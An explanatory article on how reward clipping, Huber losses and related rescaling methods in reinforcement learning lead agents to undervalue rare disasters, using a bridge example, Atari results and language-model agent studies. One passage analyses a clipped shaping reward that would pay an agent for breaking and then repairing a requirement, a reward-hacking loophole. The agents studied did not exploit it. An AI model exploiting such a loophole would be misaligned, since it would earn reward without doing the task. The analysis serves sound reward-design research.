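# How reward clipping and robust losses change what agents learn about rare disasters

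## Expected reward, value estimates and rare disasters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by numerical scores. Researchers have used it to train video game players, controllers for robots and stratospheric balloons, and chatbots. The scores can differ enormously in size, and very large ones tend to make training unstable, so engineers often limit their effect. Some cut off scores beyond a fixed value, which is called reward clipping. Others train with a robust loss, a measure of error on which a few extreme data points have little effect. Both methods often make training steadier, but they can also change what the program learns, especially about rare disasters.

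The agent is the learning program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a set of probabilities. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward t steps after that point is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

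Both the environment and the policy can be random, so the same policy can produce a different return each time. Standard reinforcement learning compares policies by their expected return, the average of all possible returns weighted by their probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises expected return. An outcome with probability p and loss L lowers the expected return by p × L, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 is as bad as a certain loss of 1. Here, a rare disaster is an outcome with a small p and a loss so large that p × L still matters.

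An agent does not know the probabilities, so it has to estimate expected returns from experience. The part that does this is the critic. In the simplest scheme the critic waits until a run ends and then moves its estimate some fraction of the way towards the return that came in. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After every step it forms a value target, the reward just received plus the discounted value that the critic itself assigns to the next state:

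value target = r + γV(s′)

TD error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The TD error is the target minus the critic's current estimate V(s), and the critic updates V(s) by adding the learning rate times that error. Suppose V(s) is 2, the reward is 1, the estimate for the next state is 3 and γ is 0.9. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the TD error is 1.7, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 2.17. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) explain in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that using an estimate of the future instead of one random sample of it often makes the updates less noisy, but introduces some bias while the estimate is still wrong. The agent then uses the critic's estimates to pick the action with the highest value, or to shift its policy towards actions with a positive advantage, meaning those that did better than the baseline expected for that situation.

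### Mean and median

The estimate a critic settles on as it moves towards its targets depends on the loss function, which sets the penalty for an error of a given size. This estimate need not be the average of the targets. A lottery with two outcomes illustrates this. It gives a reward of a with probability 1 − p and a smaller reward of b with probability p, where p is below one half. The critic's estimate is u.

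With squared error the expected loss is

(1 − p)(u − a)² + p(u − b)²

and its slope in u is 2(1 − p)(u − a) + 2p(u − b). Setting the slope to zero gives u = (1 − p)a + pb, which is the mean.

With absolute error the expected loss for any u between b and a is

(1 − p)(a − u) + p(u − b)

and the slope is 2p − 1. That is negative for every p below one half, so the loss keeps falling as u rises, all the way up to a. Above a it climbs again. The minimiser is therefore a, the median, and b has dropped out of the answer altogether. It could be −10 or minus ten million.

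Both results hold well beyond lotteries. Rowland and colleagues state that the expected return uniquely minimises the squared loss whenever the rewards have finite variance. Their learning rule for the median moves the estimate by half the learning rate, up if the return is above the estimate and down if it is below. A return that falls short by 1,000 therefore lowers the estimate by the same amount as one that falls short by 2.

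This can mislead people as well as programs. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process and always issued the true mean, while a "pessimist" said 0.05 every day. Squared error ranked the informed forecaster first, at 5.07 against 7.61. Absolute error put the pessimist marginally ahead, 0.96 to 0.97. The asset's price was usually low and occasionally leapt, so its median lay at less than half its mean, and a forecast that ignored the leaps scored well. Gneiting's remedy is to name either the loss or the desired statistic in advance, and to make sure that the two match. (A statistic here is one number that summarises a distribution, such as its mean or its median.)

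### The bridge and the detour

Suppose an agent must cross a river. Taking the bridge gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.999 and −1000 with probability 0.001. Taking the detour always gives a reward of 0.5. The episode ends after this one decision, so the reward, return and value target are equal.

The bridge has a mean of 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1000 = −0.001 and a median of +1. For the detour, both are 0.5. An agent whose critic learns means therefore takes the detour. An agent whose critic learns medians always takes the bridge and earns about half a point less per crossing on average.

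With squared error, each data point pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from it. At the true mean of −0.001, the 999 safe crossings each pull upwards by 1.001, for a total of 999.999, which exactly balances the downward pull of the single fall. With absolute error, every data point pulls equally hard, so the 999 safe crossings outweigh the one fall and the estimate moves to the median, which is 1. The median's expected absolute error is about 1, compared with about 2 for the true mean. A critic trained with absolute error can therefore have an excellent loss curve and still lead the agent to cross the bridge.

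The detour has the higher expected return here, as it would for any fall penalty above 499, so taking the bridge is a mistake by the ordinary standard of reinforcement learning. Some designers want extra caution and train on measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes, but an agent doesn't need such a measure to prefer the detour.

### Why engineers limit rewards and errors

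One reason to limit rewards or errors is stability. Take a critic that values the bridge at 1 and has a learning rate of 0.1. One fall drags the estimate to −99.1, and it takes 51 safe crossings in a row to bring it back above 0.5. In a neural network, where one set of weights serves every state, such a large update can also damage estimates for unrelated states. *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (2018) reports a similar problem in an arcade-style game with rewards between −100 and +100, where the critic's gradients exploded until the rewards were clipped. Another reason is that reward scales differ between tasks. The deep Q-network (DQN), an agent famous for playing Atari games, used one learning rate for many games with very different scores, and its designers clipped the rewards to make that workable. Their paper, whose wording *Paper 35* (2020) reproduces, warns that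 the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". The reward may also be wrong, because a sensor failed or because it was only ever a stand-in for the real goal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on scores from a model of human preferences, the score is what Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls "at best a proxy objective", and an extreme value may be an error of the scoring model.

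### Four operations called clipping

*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) lists clipped rewards, clipped errors and clipped gradients among the usual ways of limiting large updates. Probability ratios can also be clipped. These operations act at different points in the computation, and what happens to the bridge depends on which one an engineer has used.

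Reward clipping acts earliest, before rewards reach the critic. It replaces every reward outside an interval with the nearest end of that interval. DQN's interval was −1 to 1, so the reward for a fall from the bridge would reach the critic as −1. Clipping is still in use. *LongR* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason over long documents, tests a reward with a floor of −1 because the original formula has no lower limit. It reports a small gain on a reading benchmark, from 36.23 to 36.98.

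Clipping the TD error does not change the reward. The target for the fall is still −1000, and the critic computes the full error, but the update uses at most a fixed amount of it. This is the same as training with the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear beyond a threshold. A disaster produces an error in the linear range, where the loss behaves like absolute error.

Gradient clipping comes later still. The gradient is the list of adjustments to the network's weights computed from a batch of data, and the usual method shrinks the whole list when its overall length exceeds a limit. The effect on a disaster depends on the batch. If a critic has a single adjustable number, currently 0, with a squared loss and a limit of 1, a batch of 1,000 crossings with exactly one fall has an average error of −0.001. This is too small to trigger the limit, so the disaster counts in full.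 (Clipping the 1,000 errors individually before averaging would have given +0.998.) With batches of 32, about 97 per cent contain no fall. The rest have an average error of around −30 or worse, which the limit cuts to −1, so the estimate settles near 0.97 and the critic now prefers the bridge.

The last operation belongs to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy in several small steps on each batch of experience. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that collected the data. With A for the advantage, it maximises

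min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ε is a small number such as 0.2. Say the old policy crosses the bridge half the time, and one crossing ends in a fall. The advantage of that crossing is hugely negative, and the first step pushes the probability of crossing down in proportion to it. Once the probability has dropped below 0.4, ρ is under 0.8, the objective goes flat, and that fall has no further effect until the next batch. If other data in the batch had meanwhile driven the probability up to 0.7, the minimum would select the unclipped term and the push downwards would continue at full strength. As Lambert sets out case by case, the clip stops an update only where the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

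PPO's clip limits how far the policy moves per batch but doesn't change the reward, so a reward of −1000 is still −1000 in the next batch. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random rewards in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, they found that clipping provided no meaningful learning signal but had the side effect of making the models' outputs more deterministic. A reader who knows only that a model was trained with PPO's clipping can't tell whether large losses reached the critic.

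### Three ways to lose a disaster

Reward clipping can shrink the penalty for a disaster before the agent receives it. In the Space Fortress experiments, the agent lost 100 points when its ship was destroyed and 2 when it fired a missile. Clipping reduced both penalties to 1, so the agent could not tell them apart, and it learned the game only after the researchers lowered the missile penalty to 0.05. An agent can ignore the exact size of a loss when the same action always leads to it. Patterson and colleagues defend ignoring exact sizes with such a case, a grid world in which the agent walks along a cliff. Stepping off always ends in a fall, so the agent need only learn that it is worse than stepping towards the goal. On the bridge, a fall happens only once in a thousand crossings. Which route is better then depends on whether the penalty for falling is more or less than 499, and the agent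 cannot learn that from the sign of the loss.

A disaster's penalty can also be recorded at full size and still make no difference, because the critic learns a statistic that ignores the size, such as the median. After a million crossings and about a thousand falls, with every fall recorded at −1000, the median is still +1. Neither collecting more data nor restoring clipped rewards fixes this, so the loss function has to change.

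The disaster may also never occur in the data. A thousand crossings have a 37 per cent chance of containing no fall, and then the average of the observed returns is +1, the same as their median. Neither squared error nor unclipped rewards can help in that case. Experience elsewhere does not fill the gap by itself either, because basic table-based methods, as Murphy notes, update values only for the state-action pairs they visit. An agent that has crossed safely a thousand times has correctly learned the mean of the returns it observed, and it will cross again.

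## How clipped rewards change the task

Clipping to the interval [−c, c] replaces each reward r with

clip(r) = max(−c, min(c, r))

and changes nothing else. The states, the actions, the discount factor and the chances of moving from one state to another all stay the same. An agent that trains on clipped rewards is therefore solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a different reward function, and any guarantee that its algorithm finds the best policy applies to that problem. More data or a better algorithm brings it closer to the best policy for the clipped rewards, which may be a poor policy for the real ones.

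With c = 1, the reward for crossing the bridge safely is still 1, but the reward for a fall is −1 instead of −1,000. The expected reward for the bridge is now 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1 = 0.998. The detour's is still 0.5, so the agent crosses the bridge. Nothing in its training record looks wrong, because 0.998 is the correct average of the clipped rewards it received.

### The break-even cap

How large does c have to be before the agent takes the detour? Suppose a risky option gains g with probability 1 − p and otherwise loses more than c, while a safe option pays s. If the cap is high enough to leave g and s alone, the clipped value of the risky option is (1 − p)g − pc. The agent takes the risk when this exceeds s, which happens when

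c < ((1 − p)g − s) / p

For the bridge, the right-hand side is (0.999 − 0.5) / 0.001 = 499. An agent with a cap of 400 values the bridge at 0.599 and crosses. With a cap of 600, it values the bridge at 0.399 and takes the detour, even though the cap removes 40 per cent of the loss.

A cap of 600 may not work if the alternatives change, however. If the detour closes and the next best route gives a reward of 0.3, the break-even cap rises to 699 and the same agent crosses the bridge. As the safe reward approaches the bridge's true mean of −0.001, the break-even cap approaches the full 1,000. The break-even cap also rises as the disaster gets rarer, reaching 499,999 for the original detour if a fall happens once in a million crossings. To pick a harmless cap, a designer therefore needs to know roughly how likely the disaster is and what rewards the alternatives give, which is much of what the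 agent is supposed to learn in training.

A very tight cap also sends the agent to the detour. At c = 0.1, a safe crossing and the detour both give a reward of 0.1, and the bridge is slightly worse because an occasional fall gives −0.1. The clipped agent crosses only for caps between about 0.501 and 499. Below that range, it makes the right choice for a bad reason, since it would also refuse a bridge where a safe crossing gave 1,000 and a fall gave −0.2.

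### A floor on losses works like limited liability

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which converts an amount of money into how much a decision maker values it. Clipping is also a utility function, one that is a straight line between −c and c and flat on either side. Any loss larger than c therefore counts the same as a loss of c.

The owners of a limited company are in a similar position. They can lose only what they invested, and creditors bear the rest. When the company is close to bankruptcy, its owners may profit from a gamble with a large average loss, because they keep the winnings if it succeeds and lose nothing extra if it fails. An agent with c = 1 behaves the same way when it faces a certain loss of 1. It accepts a gamble that gains 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise loses 1,000, because clipping changes the gamble's average from −989.99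 to −0.98, which is better than −1.

If the designer sets a floor but no ceiling, the agent can prefer larger gambles to smaller ones. With a floor of −1, a bet that wins x with a probability of 1 per cent and loses x otherwise is worth 0.01x − 0.99 to the agent. This value turns positive once x passes 99 and keeps rising, while the bet's real average, −0.98x, keeps falling. Symmetric clipping removes this incentive by capping the winnings as well, but it also makes the agent indifferent to large rare gains. *LongR* sets only a floor, but its reward formula cannot exceed 1, so no such bet exists there.

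Clipping also applies to each reward, not to the return. With c = 1 and no discounting, a leak that gives a reward of −1 per step for 1,000 steps still lowers the return by 1,000. An explosion that does the same damage in a single step lowers it by only 1, so the agent would prefer 999 explosions to one leak.

### Clipped scores in Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DQN's designers trained agents on seven games. During training they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros alone. They still tested the agents on the real scores. Because Atari scores are whole numbers, this has the same effect as clipping to [−1, 1]. (On the bridge the two rules differ. The detour's 0.5 would become 1, and the agent would take it, just as it does with a very tight cap.)

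Most rewards in these games are either zero or larger than 1 in size. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that an agent with clipped rewards therefore maximises how often it scores rather than how much. In Pong this makes no difference, since every point is worth 1 or −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet is worth 25, but the agent receives 1 for either. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes this as aliasing, in which clipping merges rewards that may come from very different game states, so the agent only partly observes its own reward.

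*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018), which squashes value targets instead of clipping rewards, gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw and one point for each pin. After clipping, any policy that always hits at least one pin is optimal. Clipping can also make the agent prefer the worse of two throws. A throw that knocks down all ten pins 95 per cent of the time and otherwise misses averages 9.5 points, but only 0.95 after clipping. A throw that always hits exactly one pin averages 1 with or without clipping, so the agent prefers it.

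The full game of Bowling has the same problem. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) names Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping makes impossible to solve. Skiing has large negative rewards at each step. Clipping turns each one into −1, so the agent can only count steps. Yet when Schaul and colleagues compared ways of handling reward scales across 57 games, clipping produced a clearly higher mean score than the other methods. Their explanation is that many Atari games happen to suit an agent that collects as many rewards as it can, whatever their size.

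Schaul and colleagues also tried to get this benefit while still choosing behaviour by raw score. One of their agents learned ten value functions, five from clipped rewards and five from raw ones, each with a different discount factor. For every episode it picked the value function that seemed most likely to earn a high raw score. They think clipped rewards explain a good part of this agent's improvement. On the bridge this selection method would often fail, because a short run of recent episodes usually contains no fall, so the value functions that favour crossing would have the highest raw scores.

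### Rescaling instead of clipping

Dividing every reward by 1,000 before clipping at 1 would fix the problem in the bridge example. A fall would become −1, which clipping does not change, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant never changes which policy is best. The right constant is hard to choose because it differs between games and changes within a game as the agent improves. Van Hasselt and colleagues automated the choice with an algorithm called Pop-Art ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets").

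Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value targets. The network learns the normalised target (Y − μ)/σ, where Y is the raw target, and the agent converts the network's output n back into ordinary units as σn + μ. Changing μ or σ would shift the converted values for every state, even those unrelated to the latest target, so Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer whenever they change. For example, if μ is 0 and σ is 1, an output of 2 converts to a value of 2. If large targets from other states then move μ to 10 and σ to 4, the adjustment changes the output to −2, and the converted value is still 4 × (−2) + 10 = 2.

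This kind of rescaling is affine. It subtracts one number and divides by another, so it keeps averages in the same order. The bridge's rewards have a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of about 31.6. With these values for μ and σ, a safe crossing becomes about 0.03, a fall −31.6 and the detour 0.016. The bridge then averages 0, so the detour still has the higher average.

Pop-Art still limits how much a huge target can disrupt learning, because it updates μ and σ before it updates the network. If the running averages move a fraction β of the way towards each new target, no normalised target can exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, which is about 100 for β = 0.0001. Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that Pop-Art is equivalent to ordinary training in which the last layer receives the full error and the lower layers receive updates divided by σ². A fall therefore still moves the bridge's estimate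 in proportion to its size, but disturbs the lower layers less. Pop-Art doesn't make the bridge's value easier to measure. With a standard deviation of 31.6, the standard error of the average takes about 4,000 crossings to fall to 0.5, the gap between the two routes.

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested the method on a small regression problem in which a network had to output the value of a binary number. Nearly all the values lay between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth sample was 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed a low learning rate to stay stable when the huge target appeared, and it barely improved between those samples. Rescaling without the last-layer adjustment allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but errors on the smaller numbers jumped after each huge target. The full method kept the higher learning rate and avoided the jumps.

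The huge target in the regression was as rare as a fall from the bridge, but it was easier to learn because it always came with its own input, sixteen ones in a row, which the network could use to predict it. A fall and a safe crossing start from the same state, so the critic has to average them. The regression is good evidence that a rare, huge target need not ruin everything else a network has learned. Preventing that damage is one of the main reasons for clipping.

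The larger test used Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games. With raw rewards and no rescaling, the typical size of the gradients varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate could suit them all. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude and Pop-Art to less than two. Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. Measured relative to human scores, its median advantage over clipping was 0.4 per cent and its mean advantage was 34 per cent. The choice of method therefore made little difference on a typical game, but Pop-Art scored much higher than clipping on Centipede and Gopher and much lower on Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

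Clipping also changed how the agents behaved. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot down a mothership, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and it scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, with which both agents looked only about a dozen seconds ahead. The Pop-Art agent went after the mothership for its full reward without accounting for the points it would lose later, while clipping happened to hide that larger reward from the other agent.

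Clipping is much harder to remove when one network has to play every game. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on all 57 games at once. With clipped rewards, its median score was 59.7 per cent of human level. With raw rewards, the median fell to 0.3 per cent, and the agent learned nothing on at least half of the games. With Pop-Art, the same agent design scored 110.7 per cent on clipped rewards and 107.0 per cent on raw ones. Removing the clip without a replacement such as Pop-Art may therefore produce an agent that learns nothing, including about disasters.

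Few of these games contain anything like the bridge, but Asterix does. Schaul and colleagues explain that its score counter has six digits and resets to zero at 1,000,000, which gives the agent a single reward of −1,000,000. The best policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. A clipped agent has no reason to stop, because clipping makes the penalty no larger than one ordinary reward. Raw rewards caused a different problem when Schaul and colleagues trained an agent on Asterix with Pop-Art. The estimated scale jumped around, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Their own method, which divides each TD error by a factor based on all the rewards and returns seen so far, remained stable.

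### When a disaster also ends the episode

So far we have counted only the penalty for the fall itself. In many tasks a disaster also ends the episode, so the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Clipping does not remove this loss, and the Atari setup makes use of it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) lists two relevant standard settings, which are clipping rewards to [−1, 1] and ending the episode whenever the player loses a life, even though the game continues. Could the lost future reward make up for the part of the penalty that clipping removes?

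Suppose that every step after the crossing pays +1 for ever. That future is worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. With rewards clipped at 1, the two routes are worth

bridge: 0.999 × (1 + 99) − 0.001 × 1 = 99.899

detour: 0.5 + 99 = 99.5

and the agent still crosses. When γ = 0.999, the future is worth 999. The bridge then comes to 998.999 and the detour to 999.5, so the agent turns cautious.

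The future reward lost in a fall adds to the clipped penalty. The agent avoids crossing only if the total exceeds the break-even figure of 499, which requires a discount factor above about 0.998. The agent that Schaul and colleagues used has a default discount factor of 0.997. At that setting a fall forfeits about 332 in future reward, so this agent would cross as well. Raising the discount factor makes training less stable, and Pohlen and colleagues needed an additional loss term to train at 0.999.

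Even when this substitute penalty works, its size depends on how much future reward the agent loses, not on how bad the disaster is. The agent loses the same amount whether a fall does 1,000 points of damage or a million. If each later step gives a reward of 0.1 instead of 1, the agent loses only about 100 by falling, even at γ = 0.999, so it goes back to crossing. An agent that deletes a customer's files and keeps working loses no future reward.

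The effect reverses if later steps give negative reward. Suppose each step gives −1, as in a task that penalises delay, and γ is 0.99. The discounted future reward is then −99, so taking the detour is worth 0.5 − 99 = −98.5. Jumping off the bridge ends the episode with a clipped reward of −1, so the agent jumps, which it would not do with the real penalty of 1,000.

### Clipping in current agents

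Researchers differ in whether and how they limit rewards. On Atari, the clip is usually in a wrapper, a layer of code between the game and the agent, so someone who reads only the agent's code will miss it. The 2017 settings were already considered standard, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* still discusses clipping as one of the design choices behind Atari experiments. Other agents learn from raw rewards, including those of Pohlen and colleagues and most of those trained by Schaul and colleagues. Researchers who train language models often write their own reward functions and add their own limits.

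One such limit can reward an agent for doing damage and then repairing it, a problem Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained language models to do chores in a simulated household and to buy products in a simulated web shop. A reward for final success does not show which steps helped, so they added a reward for progress at each step, a technique called reward shaping. Another language model reads the finished run and marks which requirements each step met, broke or repaired. Progress is the share of requirements currently met, with less weight on any that depend on a broken one. The added reward for each step is the change in progress, clipped in most runs to between −0.3 and 0.3.

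Without the clip, the changes add up to the final level of progress, so an agent that breaks something and restores it gains nothing. The clip spoils this sum. Take three requirements, each of which depends on the one before, and suppose that the agent has met them all. It now breaks the first one, repairs it, and then meets it again:

| Step | Progress afterwards | Change | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
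| Break the first requirement | 0.17 | −0.83 | −0.3 |
| Repair it | 0.67 | +0.50 | +0.3 |
| Meet it again | 1.00 | +0.33 | +0.3 |
| Total | | 0 | +0.3 |

The agent returns to where it started with a net clipped reward of 0.3. Clipping cut the penalty for the one large step of damage by more than half, but it reduced the rewards for the two smaller recovery steps by much less.

Chen and colleagues checked whether their agents had learned to exploit this loophole. Only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of 57,600 household runs contained a cycle of breaking and repairing, and that share did not rise during training. On average, clipping removed slightly more reward than it added. The agents did not learn to use the loophole, perhaps because steps that lost progress were rare to begin with.

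Clipping did lower the success rate in the web shop. Chen and colleagues introduced it to keep the progress rewards on a similar scale to the final reward. With the limit at 0.3, their smaller model succeeded on 63.0 per cent of shopping tasks, compared with 65.9 per cent without progress rewards. With the limit at 1, which never cuts anything off, it reached 67.7 per cent. A second training run at 0.3 gave 63.2 per cent, so the low figure was probably not a fluke. Opening or abandoning a product changes several requirements at once, and the tighter limit cut off those large changes.

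They also wrote a version that carries the clipped remainder forward to later steps, but did not use it in any reported run. Under this version, an agent that broke the first requirement and left it broken would receive the full 0.83 penalty over three steps. The bridge's penalty would be restored only in a long episode. With c = 1, a loss of 1,000 takes 1,000 steps to apply, so if the fall ends the episode, the agent never receives the remaining 999.

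## Which average the Huber loss learns

Reward clipping changes the rewards that reach the critic. The Huber loss leaves the rewards alone and limits how strongly any one error can move the estimate. For an error u and a threshold κ, the loss is

L(u) = ½u² when |u| ≤ κ

L(u) = κ|u| − ½κ² when |u| > κ

The term ½κ² makes the two pieces meet at the threshold. The slope is u for small errors and κ or −κ for large ones, so it equals the error clipped to [−κ, κ]. At the minimum of the expected loss, the average slope is zero. A critic that learns from targets Y therefore settles on the value v at which

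E[clip(Y − v)] = 0

Without the clip, this condition would give the mean.

On the bridge, each safe crossing pulls the estimate up by 1 − v. A fall pulls it down by κ, as long as the fall lies more than κ below v. The two balance when (1 − p)(1 − v) = pκ, which gives

v = 1 − κp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, this is 1 − κ/999:

| Threshold κ | Learned value of the bridge | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
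| 0.1 | 0.9999 | bridge |
| 1 | 0.999 | bridge |
| 100 | 0.900 | bridge |
| 600 | 0.399 | detour |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | detour |

The agent takes the detour only when κ is above 499.5. When κ is about 1,000 or more, the error from a fall is within the threshold, so the critic learns the true mean.

The switch comes at almost the same point as for reward clipping, where the break-even cap was 499. The two methods differ when the limits are very tight. A reward clip of 0.1 made the agent take the detour because it also cut the reward for a safe crossing. The Huber loss measures errors from the current estimate, so a critic with κ = 0.1 still learns a value of 0.5 for the detour and almost 1 for the bridge.

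### Between the median and the mean

Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the value that minimises the expected Huber loss the Huber mean. It is one of the Huber functionals, a family that includes versions that penalise errors more in one direction than in the other. The Huber mean approaches the median as κ shrinks towards zero and the mean as κ grows. Taggart proves that it depends only on the part of the distribution within κ of itself. With κ = 1, raising the penalty for a fall from 1,000 to a million would leave the bridge's Huber mean at 0.999.

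The Huber mean usually lies between the median and the mean, but it can fall outside that range. Suppose an option gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.3, −9 with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. Its mean and median are both 0, but a critic trained with a Huber loss at κ = 3 values it at 0.67, because the reward of −9 affects the estimate no more than a reward of −3 would. A matching mean and median therefore don't show that a Huber loss is harmless.

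Ignoring the size of large errors can be sensible. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart works, scores its temperature forecasts with a Huber loss and a threshold of 3 °C. Its staff thought that the public would forgive several one-degree errors more readily than a single four-degree error, but that a nine-degree error hurt the bureau's reputation little more than an eight-degree one. Absolute error doesn't reflect the first judgment and squared error doesn't reflect the second, but the Huber loss reflects both. It suits these forecasts because the harm from a bad forecast levels off as the error grows, which isn't true of the harm from a fall from the bridge.

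Suppose an investor buys the outcome of a crossing under a contract that caps both profit and loss at κ. The Huber mean is the price at which the investor breaks even on average. When κ is 1, the investor should pay up to 0.999 for a crossing whose real average outcome is slightly negative.

The threshold is in the same units as the rewards, so the effect of a value such as κ = 1 depends on their scale. Dividing all the rewards by 1,000 while keeping κ at 1 has the same effect as raising κ to 1,000. Patterson and colleagues suggest using Pop-Art's automatic rescaling to make the threshold less dependent on the task. This would help only a little on the bridge. The standard deviation of the rewards there is about 31.6, so a threshold of 1 in normalised units is 31.6 in the original ones. With that threshold, the critic values the bridge at 0.968.

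### The disaster drops out where chance decides

Suppose now that the penalty comes one step after the fall instead of in the same step. The rope snaps with probability 0.001, and one step later the agent hits the water and receives −1000. Every target for the state after the rope snaps is −1000, so its Huber mean is also −1000, but the critic takes longer to learn this value than it would with squared error. With κ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each fall lowers the estimate by 0.1, so getting from 0 to −1000 takes about 10,000 falls, or ten million crossings. With squared error and the same learning rate, the estimate is within 1 per cent of −1000 after 44 falls.

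With the Huber loss, the critic never learns the correct value of the state before the rope snaps. That state's target is −1000 once in a thousand crossings and 1 otherwise, so its value settles at 0.999 even if the critic has learned the doomed state's value perfectly. With reward clipping, the doomed state itself gets the wrong value, −1, and the critic then averages correctly over that value in every earlier state.

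Would it help if the danger became visible gradually? Suppose a rope frays with probability 0.1. If it does, a plank cracks with probability 0.1, and if the plank cracks, the agent falls with probability 0.1. If any of these events doesn't happen, the agent gets across and receives 1. The overall chance of a fall is still one in a thousand.

| State | Chance of a fall | True mean | Value at κ = 1 | κ needed for a value below 0.5 |
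|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.999 | 450 |
| Rope frayed | 0.01 | −9.01 | 0.989 | 45 |
| Plank cracked | 0.1 | −99.1 | 0.889 | 4.5 |

Only the last step involves an error larger than κ. The Huber mean there is 1 − κ/9, and the values of the two earlier states are ordinary averages of the values that follow them. The warnings barely help at the start, where they lower the threshold the agent needs from 499.5 to 450.

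They help more if the agent can still turn back for a reward of 0.5. The best policy is then to start across and retreat if a plank cracks, which averages 0.995. An agent with κ = 10 learns to do this because it values the cracked plank at about −0.11. An agent with κ = 1 values it at 0.889, despite the one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000, and walks on. With κ = 1, the critic would learn the correct mean at every stage only if the danger emerged so gradually that no single step changed the value by more than 1, so reaching a loss of 1,000 would take about 1,000 steps.

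### Clipping the error of a sample or of a state

Patterson and colleagues use the Huber loss in a way that avoids this problem. DQN and similar agents apply it to each sampled TD error δ, and so minimise the average of L(δ). Patterson and colleagues first average the TD errors in each state s and then apply the loss to that average:

usual method: E[L(δ) | s]

their method: L(E[δ | s])

For an estimate v, the average error on the bridge is −0.001 − v. This is zero only when v is the true mean, −0.001, so a Huber loss on the average error is smallest there whatever the threshold, and the agent takes the detour. In any task where the critic can store a separate value for each state, squared, absolute and Huber losses on the average error are all minimized by the true expected return.

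The losses differ when the critic can't fit every state's value accurately, for example because a small network must give two different states similar values. Squared error gives the most weight to the states with the largest errors. Minimizing the Huber loss can leave a few large errors if this makes the other states more accurate. It is therefore robust to unusual states, while the usual method is robust to unusual outcomes within a state.

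The average error in a state is hard to use because the agent observes only one outcome at a time, and squaring a single TD error also counts bad luck as error. On the bridge, the average squared error is about 1,001 even when the estimate is exactly right. Removing this effect directly would take two independent outcomes from the same state, which an agent can rarely get. Patterson and colleagues instead train a second estimator, h(s), to predict the average TD error, and clip its prediction. Because h learns by squared error from unclipped TD errors, a fall counts in full toward the prediction before it is clipped.

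QRC-Huber, the algorithm they use to train agents, also keeps the full TD error in its main update. The clipped prediction appears only in a correction for the value of the next state. A bridge crossing has no next state, so QRC-Huber makes the same update there as ordinary TD learning with squared error. You therefore can't tell from the word "Huber" in an algorithm's name whether the critic will learn the mean.

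It is also hard to say in general what DQN converges to when it uses the Huber loss. DQN computes its targets with a frozen copy of the critic that it periodically replaces, so the objective keeps changing. Patterson and colleagues describe the eventual solution as an open question. The values for the bridge avoid this problem because each is calculated by working backwards through a short episode, with a separate value for every state.

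### Tests on small prediction problems

Patterson and colleagues compared the solutions their losses produced on several small problems in which the critic could not represent the true values exactly. In one, the critic had a single signal for two states, one that the agent passed through briefly and one where it stayed for a long time. The squared loss gave a solution about twenty times worse than the Huber loss did, because it fitted the large error in the rarely visited state at the expense of the common one. On two ordinary random walks, of 5 and 19 states, the squared loss did slightly better.

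Another problem, called Outlier, closely resembles the bridge. The agent has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 immediately. Otherwise it enters a random walk of 49 states that ends with a reward of −1 or +1. The critic represents all 50 states with five features from a random network. The Huber loss performed slightly better than squared error on this problem.

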